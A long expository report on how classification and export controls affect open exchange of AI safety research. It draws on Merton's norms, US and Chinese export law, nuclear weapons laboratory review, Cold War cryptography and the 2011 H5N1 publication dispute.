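# Open scientific exchange on AI safety research under classification and export controls

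## The norm of judging findings regardless of origin, and the rules that limit it

AI safety researchers work to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities and try to prevent their misuse. Like other scientists, they publish papers, share data and check one another's results across borders. Some of their results concern matters that governments guard closely, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Two bodies of law then apply. Classification restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. Export controls require a licence to send specified goods, software or technical information abroad or share them with foreign persons.

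Classification and export control laws treat people differently depending on their nationality and employer. Scientists have long held that neither should affect whether they accept a finding, a principle sociologists call universalism. Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and virologists all faced the conflict between this principle and security law before AI researchers did.

### Merton's norm and the case against it

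The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave universalism its standard formulation in a 1942 essay now known as "The Normative Structure of Science". He wanted to identify the shared values that let science produce reliable knowledge, and he named four: universalism; "communism", the common ownership of findings; disinterestedness, which directs scientists to the common enterprise rather than private gain; and organised scepticism, the habit of scrutinising a claim before accepting it.

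Merton's norm of universalism covers both how scientists judge claims and who may become a scientist. Scientists should hold every claim to "pre-established impersonal criteria", meaning agreement with observation and with what they already know, and should ignore the race, nationality or class of the person who made it. Merton took his examples from the politics of his day. A Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process for making ammonia, nor could a hater of England repeal the law of gravitation. He also argued that keeping anyone out of a scientific career for a reason other than incompetence slows the growth of knowledge, so he treated free access to scientific work as a requirement of science itself as well as a matter of fairness.

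Merton did not suppose that scientists live up to this norm in wartime. When international conflict puts national loyalty first, he wrote, a scientist faces incompatible demands from science and the nation. His example was from 1914, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war. Researchers on both sides went on to disparage enemy science as biased, dishonest and incompetent. Each side accused the other of nationalistic bias. Merton argued that this works as an accusation only among people who already accept that bias is wrong in science, since in most other settings the same conduct would pass for patriotism.

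Universalism is often confused with the norm that Merton called "communism" and this report calls communal sharing. Communal sharing holds that findings belong to the community, so a discoverer may claim recognition for them but not ownership, and secrecy is a breach. A laboratory that publishes nothing breaks this norm, even though it treats foreigners the same as everyone else. A journal that returns papers from Iran unread but prints everything it accepts breaks universalism and leaves communal sharing largely intact.

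The best-known doubt about whether scientists ever followed these norms came from Ian Mitroff, who interviewed scientists studying the Apollo Moon rocks and published the results in 1974. He found a counter-norm for each of Merton's norms. Secrecy countered communal sharing, as scientists protected their newest findings to secure priority. Particularism countered universalism, as they judged new work by the reputation and past output of the person or group behind it. A firm commitment to one's own theories countered organised scepticism.

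One reply is that a norm can guide conduct even when people break it. Drivers speed, but the speed limit still determines who gets a fine. In Merton's reading of 1914, the people who broke the scientific norm still appealed to it. This reply answers the observation that scientists fall short of the norm well, but it is a less good answer to Mitroff's stronger suggestion that the counter-norms are also useful. A reviewer with two hundred papers to sort has some reason to look first at those from a group with a good record. Even if that is right, it supports judging by track record, which is at least evidence of the work's quality. Nationality is much weaker evidence, and security rules do not use it to judge quality.

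### Three questions to ask of a rule

"Openness" covers too many things to be much use in comparing rules. It helps to put three questions to each of them:

- Access: who may see the finding?
- Participation: who may submit work, or take part in producing it?
- Criteria: by what standard do reviewers judge the finding?

Universalism in its core sense concerns the criteria used to judge findings. The question of who may participate in research corresponds to what Merton wrote about careers. Access to findings falls mainly under the norm of communal sharing, though a rule that opens a finding to one nationality and closes it to another violates both norms.

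Classification can restrict who reads a finding without changing the criteria for judging it. Suppose a government laboratory discovers a way around an AI model's safeguards that produces workable instructions for a nerve agent, and the government classifies the report. Foreign chemists cannot read it, and neither can most citizens, so access is restricted partly by nationality. Inside the laboratory, cleared reviewers rerun the attack, count how often it succeeds and have a specialist check the chemistry. They would reject a flawed report just as quickly if the director had written it, so the criteria remain impersonal. Classification does leave fewer people able to spot a mistake, which weakens organised scepticism but not universalism.

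### How classification and export controls work

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, allows only certain officials to make the initial decision to classify information. The official must conclude that disclosure could damage national security, choose a level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and set a date or event for declassification. The information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. A private researcher's independent result therefore normally stays outside the system. The large exception is nuclear weapons information, which US law treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

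Export controls reach much further into private work, because they apply to information that nobody has stamped secret. The US has two main regimes. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the State Department runs them. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civil and military applications, and the Commerce Department runs those. A university that wants to share technical information with a foreign colleague works through roughly these steps:

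1. It checks whether the information falls outside the rules altogether, because it is already public or comes from research meant for publication.
2. If not, it looks for the technology on the ITAR's Munitions List and then on the EAR's Commerce Control List, where entries often carry technical thresholds.
3. It considers the recipient. Under the EAR the same technology may go freely to one country and need a licence for another, and the recipient's employer and intended use matter as well.
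4. If a licence is necessary, it applies to the department in charge. A licence is permission for a particular transfer to a particular recipient, and the department can refuse it or attach conditions.

A transfer can count as an export without crossing a border. When a researcher in Boston shows controlled technical information to a Chinese doctoral student at the next desk, US law treats the act as an export to China, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. The EAR do not apply the rule to foreigners with permanent residence in the US, so it can cover one Chinese student and not another. Export controls are therefore openly particularist about who may participate, because they restrict students by nationality and residence status regardless of the quality of their work.

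States coordinate many of their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement dating from 1996 that does not include China. In *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Håvard Rustad Markussen writes that Russia often blocks consensus on changes, and argues that governments increasingly turn to sanctions and national lists instead.

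### The exemption for fundamental research

Most university science is exempt from these rules because of a Cold War compromise. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which defined fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers would normally publish and share freely with their peers. It committed the government to leaving those results unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the government was to use classification. The directive was meant to give researchers a clear choice between open and secret work, with no ambiguous category in between.

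Technology that arises during or results from fundamental research is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if the researchers intend to publish it. They lose this exclusion if they accept restrictions on publication for national security or proprietary reasons. The exclusion also does not cover technology they bring into the project, so a team that can publish its own results freely may still need a licence before a foreign member can handle controlled technology that a company has supplied.

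Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a legal briefing from early 2026, treats NSDD-189 as current policy but describes mounting pressure on it. In January 2021 the first Trump administration issued NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum on protecting research from foreign governments. The Biden administration followed with guidance that required universities to disclose more and to run research security programmes. A public policy professor at Ohio State University, replying to Markussen in Issues in Science and Technology's *Google “Toaster Laser”* (2025), wrote that the memorandum "extended controls even to basic research". That is true only loosely, because disclosure duties are a burden and may deter people, but they are not licensing requirements and do not stop anyone publishing.

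Funding conditions are stricter. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding universities for fundamental research in collaboration with foreign academic institutions on the 1286 List, or with anyone those institutions employ. An assistant secretary can waive the ban. The Association of American Universities reports that Congress extended the restriction to fiscal 2026. The list has 130 entries, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian or Iranian, and an expansion in July 2026 added prominent civilian universities, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026).

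In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties within two weeks or risk their federal funding (Peck 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The department later counted more than 80 termination-related actions. In its statement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer ran as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, it described some of these as "precautionary terminations" of ties with organisations that were not on the list.

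The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, is moving the same way. On 8 July 2026 it announced a ban on using its money for research collaborations with organisations on several government restricted-party lists, or with their employees. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) explains that senior researchers would have to certify compliance when they submit a proposal, and that NSF plans to start in fiscal 2027. NSF had previously decided case by case, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). The White House has not settled on closing research across the board. Its August 2026 strategy calls for both "novel security solutions" in research and efforts to attract top foreign talent, according to Nextgov's *White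 House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

None of these measures stops an American from publishing a result or a Chinese scientist from reading it. The 1985 promise concerned results, so on its face it still holds. But the measures have narrowed who can take part in research, based on the collaborator's employer.

### The Norwegian microscope case

A case at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim suggests that such rules also matter to people who do not work on missiles. In late 2018 and early 2019, a German-Iranian professor of materials science let four visiting doctoral students from Iran use a scanning electron microscope. The professor had no licence from the foreign ministry. These microscopes have been on sale since the 1960s, and the rector of the University of Oslo compared them to a knife and fork for a materials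 laboratory. According to Times Higher Education's *Norway jails researcher who let Iranians use microscope* (2022), the matter came to light because a colleague complained that the laboratory was too busy.

Police arrested the professor in December 2019. By October 2021 he faced charges under sanctions, export control and data breach law (European Sanctions, *Norway charges violations of sanctions on Iran*, 2021). In November 2022 Oslo District Court sentenced him to eight months in prison. The judges reasoned that the students had examined metal alloys with potential military uses and that he might have helped Iran's nuclear weapons programme. They took four months off the sentence because the department's routines were deficient.

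On appeal in December 2023, the court acquitted him of breaking the export control rules and the Iran sanctions, the Norwegian research magazine Forskerforum reported. It held that using the microscope for basic research needs no licence if the relevant knowledge is already in the public domain, and that both conditions were met. The exemptions protected him from conviction, but only four years after his arrest. Markussen writes that the ordeal ended the man's academic career, although Times Higher Education had found him working at a university in Qatar in 2022.

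Sources disagree about why the microscope was under export control. Markussen describes it as a dual-use item under Norwegian law. HK-dir's *Export control of technology transfer and international sanctions*, the official guidance for Norwegian universities as edited in February 2026, places it under the Iran regulations and not on the dual-use list. If the official account also holds for 2018, the licence requirement depended on the guests being Iranian, and a visitor from Brazil could have used the same microscope without a licence.

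Norwegian institutions grew more cautious after the conviction and stayed that way after the acquittal. A former colleague testified that he had never applied for a licence when he gave Iranian and Chinese students access to the microscope. After the conviction, he said, everything went through the university's head of security. The research institute NORCE stopped hiring people from Iran, China and Russia. Forskerforum reported that NTNU's technology faculties received 234 applications from those three countries in 2022 and hired one person. Without the hiring rate for other applicants, it is impossible to tell from that figure how much the rules contributed, though it probably doesn't reflect normal hiring.

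In August 2025 Norway revised its rules to use technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to proven operation. Technology at levels 1 and 2 needs no licence, levels 3 and 4 are judged case by case, and listed technology at level 5 or above needs a licence. Universities may share dual-use technology inside Norway with citizens of NATO and European Economic Area countries without a licence. Iranians still need prior permission to use equipment listed in the annexes to the Iran regulations. HK-dir also tells anyone who publishes to check first whether the text contains licensable technology, and to apply for a licence if it does. American researchers normally do not have to do this for publishable results from fundamental research.

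### Chinese controls

China also restricts what leaves the country, so a Chinese scientist may need permission at home to share a finding before any American rule applies. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items and related technical data. It applies to transfers out of the country and, similar to the American rule on deemed exports, to Chinese citizens or organisations providing controlled items to foreigners. A separate government catalogue lists technologies that nobody may export or that require an export licence. In 2020 the authorities added several AI technologies to it, including speech recognition and the recommendation methods behind personalised feeds.

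China's data and secrecy laws further restrict exchange. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, holders of data the state deems "important" face a security review before sending it abroad. Rules on scientific data from 2018 require government-funded scientists to submit their data to their own institution before giving it to a foreign journal that asks for it. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology among other fields. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to leave the country, and restrictions on travel and new employment continue for a time after they leave those jobs.

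It is harder to establish whether travel limits extend to AI researchers without such posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The report described this as guidance, not a published rule, so it is unclear whom it covers. Informal guidance can still be effective, particularly with people whose companies depend on the government's goodwill.

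### Where AI safety research meets these rules

Export control lists were not written with AI safety papers in mind, so applying them to such papers takes some interpretation. Under the usual test, as described by Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, controls on technology attach to a listed item and cover only information "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. Basic machine-learning algorithms mostly don't meet this test because they serve so many purposes, but a dataset or trained model built for a sensitive purpose may. Even unlisted technology can need a licence under a catch-all rule if it is destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Brockmann warns that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

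By that test, much AI safety research should be unrestricted. Alignment research looks for training methods that make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model computes internally. Oversight research builds monitors that catch a model misbehaving. These methods are general, and researchers usually publish them. A project's materials are more likely to cause problems than its findings, for instance if it uses an unreleased model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run and alter the model. Some universities are still cautious. *National AI Security Strategies* (Glass, Kaya-Kaşıkcı, Chacon Camero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology requires additional review for collaborations on AI algorithms and large language models, but it cites no document for the claim.

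Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help with serious harm, are the type of AI safety research most likely to contain controlled information. Testing whether a model can assist with a weapon requires written questions, a record of the model's answers and an expert's marks, all of which may be sensitive. Nuclear questions carry the greatest legal risk because a special secrecy rule covers nuclear weapons information. Chemical, biological and cyberattack questions come next. Research on safeguards can also contain controlled information, since the proof that an attack on a model's defences works is often the harmful answer the model gives.

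An evaluator can publish a test score but withhold the questions. Foreign researchers then know the conclusion but cannot judge it by the ordinary criteria, because they cannot check whether the questions were hard, the marking was sound, or the answers were already in a textbook.

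## Nuclear weapons laboratories: review inside secrecy and safety shared with an adversary

American nuclear weapons scientists have worked since the 1940s under tighter secrecy than most AI researchers face today. To check their results, they built classified journals, conferences and reviews. They also shared some of their safety knowledge with the country their weapons were aimed at.

### The born-secret doctrine and the *Progressive* case

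The American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics* traces the special secrecy rule for nuclear weapons information to the drafting of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The bill sent to Congress in 1945 let the government withhold only information it had specifically classified, but the law President Truman signed the next year made information secret unless the government had specifically declassified it. The 1954 Act that replaced it kept this principle, which covers data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. The legal name for such data is Restricted Data, and lawyers call it "born secret".

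In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson illustrate the doctrine's reach with John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. The Act punishes anyone who communicates Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. It also lets the Attorney General ask a court to prevent a disclosure. Zhang and Henderson argue that the doctrine could extend to the output of an AI model.

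Its main test in court came in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer without a security clearance, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued, arguing that even if the individual facts were public, Morland had set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". With some apprehension, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction blocking publication in advance, a step American courts very rarely take.

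The defence could hardly dispute the government's technical claims without experts who were allowed to read the evidence. *Born Secret*, a book about the case by scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, reports that the Department of Energy gave two of them security clearances so that they could assist the defendants. The government therefore controlled who could check its claims, though it gave access to experts working for the defence.

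*The Progressive* appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, Chuck Hansen, an amateur bomb historian, described much of the same information in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day because there was little left to protect, and Morland's article appeared that November. The appeals court never decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to stop private citizens from publishing ideas they have worked out themselves, and the question is still open.

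### A scientific community behind the fence

Leading Manhattan Project scientists wrote the first principles for declassifying atomic research, according to *Security Classification of Information*, and the earliest policies needed Truman's approval. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, described scientists as the referees in a tug-of-war between security and openness.

The laboratories recreated the institutions of ordinary science for work that stayed secret. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a classified community with its own conferences, publications and interlocking committees. He attributes scientists' acceptance of secrecy to pragmatism and patriotism.

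The nuclear weapons community still has its own journals. Los Alamos National Laboratory publishes *Weapons Review Letters*, which readers need permission and a clearance to see. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) reports that a recent project on the history of fusion research produced 35 papers for the journal, 14 of which were unclassified and also appeared in an open journal. One of the 35 discusses errors in the open literature about inventions credited to Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Judging by its markings, that paper is probably not among the 14, so the historians who made the errors probably cannot read it.

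Nobody knows how large the secret literature is, but *Removing Knowledge*, by the historian of science Peter Galison, argues that it is probably much larger than the open literature. Much of it may not need protection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, a Defense Science Board task force concluded in 1970 that the government could benefit from cutting the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. The task force also thought complete openness might bring more gain than loss, but called it impractical at the time.

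Classified work also isolated some weapons scientists from other researchers. Some at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, said they had lost touch with mainstream research. Others described academics who refused to send draft papers to anyone doing classified work.

### Were claims judged impersonally?

For most of the Cold War, weapons designers had an unusually impersonal judge. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and a design that failed had failed whoever's it was. National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) treats these tests as the definitive check on designers' work. (NNSA is the agency that oversees the three weapons laboratories.)

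In 1952 the government had also founded a rival to Los Alamos, the Livermore laboratory in California, with instructions to pursue different designs. Livermore's first few bombs failed, but by 1955 its designs were succeeding, and the two laboratories went on to hold more than 50 formal design competitions. The National Academies' committee credits the arrangement with reducing groupthink. Galison traces Livermore's founding to mistrust that grew out of the tension between security and scientific exchange. The two explanations are compatible. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, thought Los Alamos was neglecting it.

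When testing stopped in 1992, the laboratories had to rely much more on review. Each now takes part in roughly 800 weapons-related reviews a year, about half of them purely internal. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work on the nuclear part of a warhead. They use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves, so agreement between them is better evidence than two runs of the same program. Since 2008 each director has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory for an independent assessment of his own laboratory's weapons. The team reports to the director who asked, and no funding depends on the answer. Former directors told the National Academies that this works because neither laboratory wins or loses.

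Engineers at Sandia made a mathematical error in work on a safety signal, part of the system that arms and fires a warhead. In-house reviewers missed it, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it. The US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In keeping with universalism, Sandia's engineers accepted the correction even though it came from a foreigner new to the field. But he could see the work only because Britain is a close nuclear ally, and an equally able mathematician from Brazil would not have had access.

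In 1989 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz distinguished between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and errors that powerful people cherish. Sandia's error was ordinary, but Livermore's X-ray laser of the 1980s, meant to use a nuclear explosion to shoot down missiles, was closer to a cherished one. After a test in December 1983, Teller told the White House science adviser that the project was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this badly overstated the results and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not send it. Los Alamos scientists later showed that the concept was infeasible. Review by a rival laboratory eventually worked, but in the meantime officials had heard a famous physicist's optimistic account, which few outsiders could contradict.

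Reviews between competing teams can also cause resentment. In the 2000s Los Alamos and Livermore produced competing designs for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting that included Pentagon officials. Both designs improved, but the resentment remained when the National Academies' committee reported in 2015. The committee thought the scientists should have had a chance to answer technical criticism among themselves before facing their customers.

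Secrecy's most lasting harm is probably that it leaves few people able to review the work. Only two American laboratories can fully check each other's nuclear designs, and as staff move between them and share computer codes, the laboratories may begin to make the same mistakes. The National Academies warned in 2015 that within a decade or so neither laboratory would have any scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons. A classified field must train and clear replacements rather than recruit reviewers from anywhere, as an open field can. The Academies' committee still found peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust", though it relied heavily on examples the laboratories had supplied.

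### Permissive action links

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It blocks arming until someone enters the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer cannot easily set the weapon off. American engineers developed the first PALs around 1960, when the United States kept many of its warheads at allied bases in Europe. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them installed on the weapons there.

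American officials wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to have locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American devices in a speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan and encouraged the Soviet Union to take similar precautions. A public speech required no treaty and no visits to weapons plants. McNaughton explained what the locks were for and roughly what they did, but withheld the circuit designs, the codes and how a lock connected to a particular warhead. It is hard to say how much the speech changed Soviet practice, because Moscow had its own reasons to want tight control over its officers.

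Newer PALs are harder to explain fully without also explaining part of the weapon, because engineers built them deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not simply bypass them. The Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s, and the Bush administration later withheld it from Pakistan. The New York Times reported in 2007 that officials in both cases feared the recipient would learn too much about American weapons. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, told the paper that any country acquiring nuclear weapons should get this kind of help.

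### The laboratory-to-laboratory programme

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, American officials worried that Russia's underpaid guards and poor record-keeping would let nuclear material go missing. In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors then visited the Russian laboratories in their closed cities. The scientists began with basic physics, including joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields. From 1994 the laboratories worked directly with each other on protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

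The Americans handed over equipment and methods for guarding material, including radiation detectors for gates, tamper-evident seals, computerised inventories and training in how to use them. A separate aid programme supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit and upgrades for the railcars that carried them. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran from 1994 to 2005, scientists also discussed safe storage and ways of verifying disarmament.

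They used security guidelines agreed in advance to decide what to share. In general, they shared procedures and abstract techniques but not specific designs. The warhead exchange covered only unclassified information. In the mid-1990s the two governments discussed another agreement for classified data but never concluded it. To protect its own secrets, Russia kept Americans out of many of the most sensitive buildings, which made it harder for them to confirm that the equipment they had paid for was in use.

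Similar contacts with China were more fragile. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), which draws on Hecker's long career in the US nuclear weapons complex, describes Chinese delegations touring Los Alamos in 1978 and 1979 to see its work on basic physics, fusion and solar energy. Their hosts kept them away from sensitive facilities and classified information. Even unclassified visits could yield something useful. Agnew later visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, the first Westerner to do so. With his hosts' agreement, he took home pieces of drilled rock because American colleagues wanted to know how the ground there affected seismic signals.

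A formal exchange on arms control and nuclear security began in 1994 and ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead secrets. Hecker rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. He thinks people who hold it underestimate Chinese scientists and ignore what cooperation achieved, including better protection of China's nuclear materials. He is a committed advocate of such exchanges, but the record he describes shows that a collaboration can follow its security rules and still become politically impossible.

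### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI governance researchers have drawn practical lessons from these exchanges. Scientists in rival countries should get to know each other before a crisis makes cooperation urgent. They should start with threats from criminals and terrorists, which both governments want to prevent, and with widely used AI models rather than the most advanced ones. They should share protocols and general techniques, and keep a low public profile. This advice is sensible, but it rests on a few cases, all involving the United States and known mostly from English-language sources.

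It also depends on being able to separate safety from capability, which is harder in AI. A Soviet engineer who read McNaughton's speech learned nothing that would make a bomb more powerful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly for safety. Companies later used it to turn models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them far more useful and easier to sell. Sharing a better method for controlling a model may therefore also help a rival build a more capable one.

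Sharing only general ideas also gives less protection in AI than in nuclear weapons work. An engineer who knows that coded locks exist still needs years of work to fit one to a particular warhead. In machine learning, a competent team may be able to reproduce a method within weeks from a short description. The closest AI equivalents to a warhead lock are probably measures such as protecting model weights from theft or logging who has used them, because they restrict access without making the model more capable.

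## Cryptography and bird flu: government review of papers before publication

The academic cryptographers of the 1970s and the bird flu researchers of 2011 worked at universities and medical centres, often on public grants, and expected to publish. Unlike weapons designers, they had not accepted secrecy when they took the job. In both fields, officials tried to intervene when papers were about to reach a conference or a journal.

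### The NSA and academic cryptography

For decades the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had done most of the advanced American work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a shared key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon turned the idea into a working system, RSA.

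The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. It also wanted to protect American equipment. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that some encoding machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War, so a theoretical advance could shorten the life of hardware that was expensive to replace. But businesses increasingly needed good encryption against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could also harm national security.

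In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), giving only his home address. He warned that presenting the cryptography papers at a planned symposium might expose the authors and the institute to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, though faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would give the speakers legal support. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

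The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep the principles of his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order came six months after the university applied for a patent on the device, and it included no justification, end date or route of appeal. The government lifted it in June 1978, after protests.

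The NSA also had some influence over funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had agreed to send it cryptography proposals for comment, provided the NSA gave reasons for any objection. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Rivest and Adleman and suggested they apply to it for support instead. NSF funded both men anyway. Adleman's grant required him to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, negotiated different wording for his grant. It thought the requirement unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

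### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

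In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial, which would work like this:

1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and announce which research areas it wanted to see.
2. An author in one of those areas would send the NSA a manuscript at the same time as submitting it to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could.
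4. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could still ignore the advice.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one.

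By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It raised national security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. The agency judged papers by their likely effect on American codes and codebreaking, regardless of the author's nationality. The record is good, but it covers only authors who chose to take part, and someone with an alarming result might have stayed away. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper could be published before anyone stopped it, because journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency.

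The scheme later fell out of use, probably because researchers had less and less reason to take part. One reason to cooperate had been fear of the export rules, but by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying them to publications was unconstitutional, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, complained that the government had too little control over nongovernmental cryptography. The field was also outgrowing the small circle of colleagues the group had designed the scheme for, as companies took an interest in encryption.

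In 1989, a company's voluntary promise not to publish a paper failed to keep it secret. Xerox had sent the NSA a paper on fast encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed when the agency asked it not to publish. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who posted it on the internet.

### Encryption code as a munition

The government controlled software more tightly. Encryption programs were on the US Munitions List with tanks and missiles, so sending one abroad required a licence. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials also used the rules on technical data to restrict academic research at open meetings inside the United States, reasoning that foreigners might be in the audience.

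Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

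Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to teach a course on computers and the law, but the export rules barred him from discussing technical details of encryption with foreign students. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court agreed that source code has First Amendment protection, and sent his case back to the lower court to consider under the new rules. Neither case reached the Supreme Court. The two cases made export licensing of published code legally risky for the government, but did not settle how far such licensing could go.

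By then the controls were failing. Activists had printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and in 1991 Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for strong encryption. American companies were selling weakened versions of their products abroad and worrying about foreign competitors. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules, and in January 2000 it dropped most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption software. The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they did not keep the knowledge inside the United States.

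### Two papers on H5N1

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely passes between humans. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

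The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel, to review both papers. In 2005 the board had supported full publication of research on the 1918 influenza virus, but in December 2011 its members unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the Dutch and American teams' experiments. They judged that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit to vaccines and disease monitoring, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board could only advise, and the final decision was up to the journals.

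The board and the journal editors wanted scientists with a legitimate need to get the missing details privately. Philip Campbell of *Nature* and Bruce Alberts of *Science* argued that flu researchers needed the full methods to protect the public. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) quotes Alberts as saying that his journal preferred full publication because there was no mechanism for reaching the scientists who needed the details.

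Nobody managed to build a mechanism for sharing the details only with selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, in which countries, and then stop them from passing the details on. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, Ken Berns, a member of the board, said that there was no good international way to forward the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

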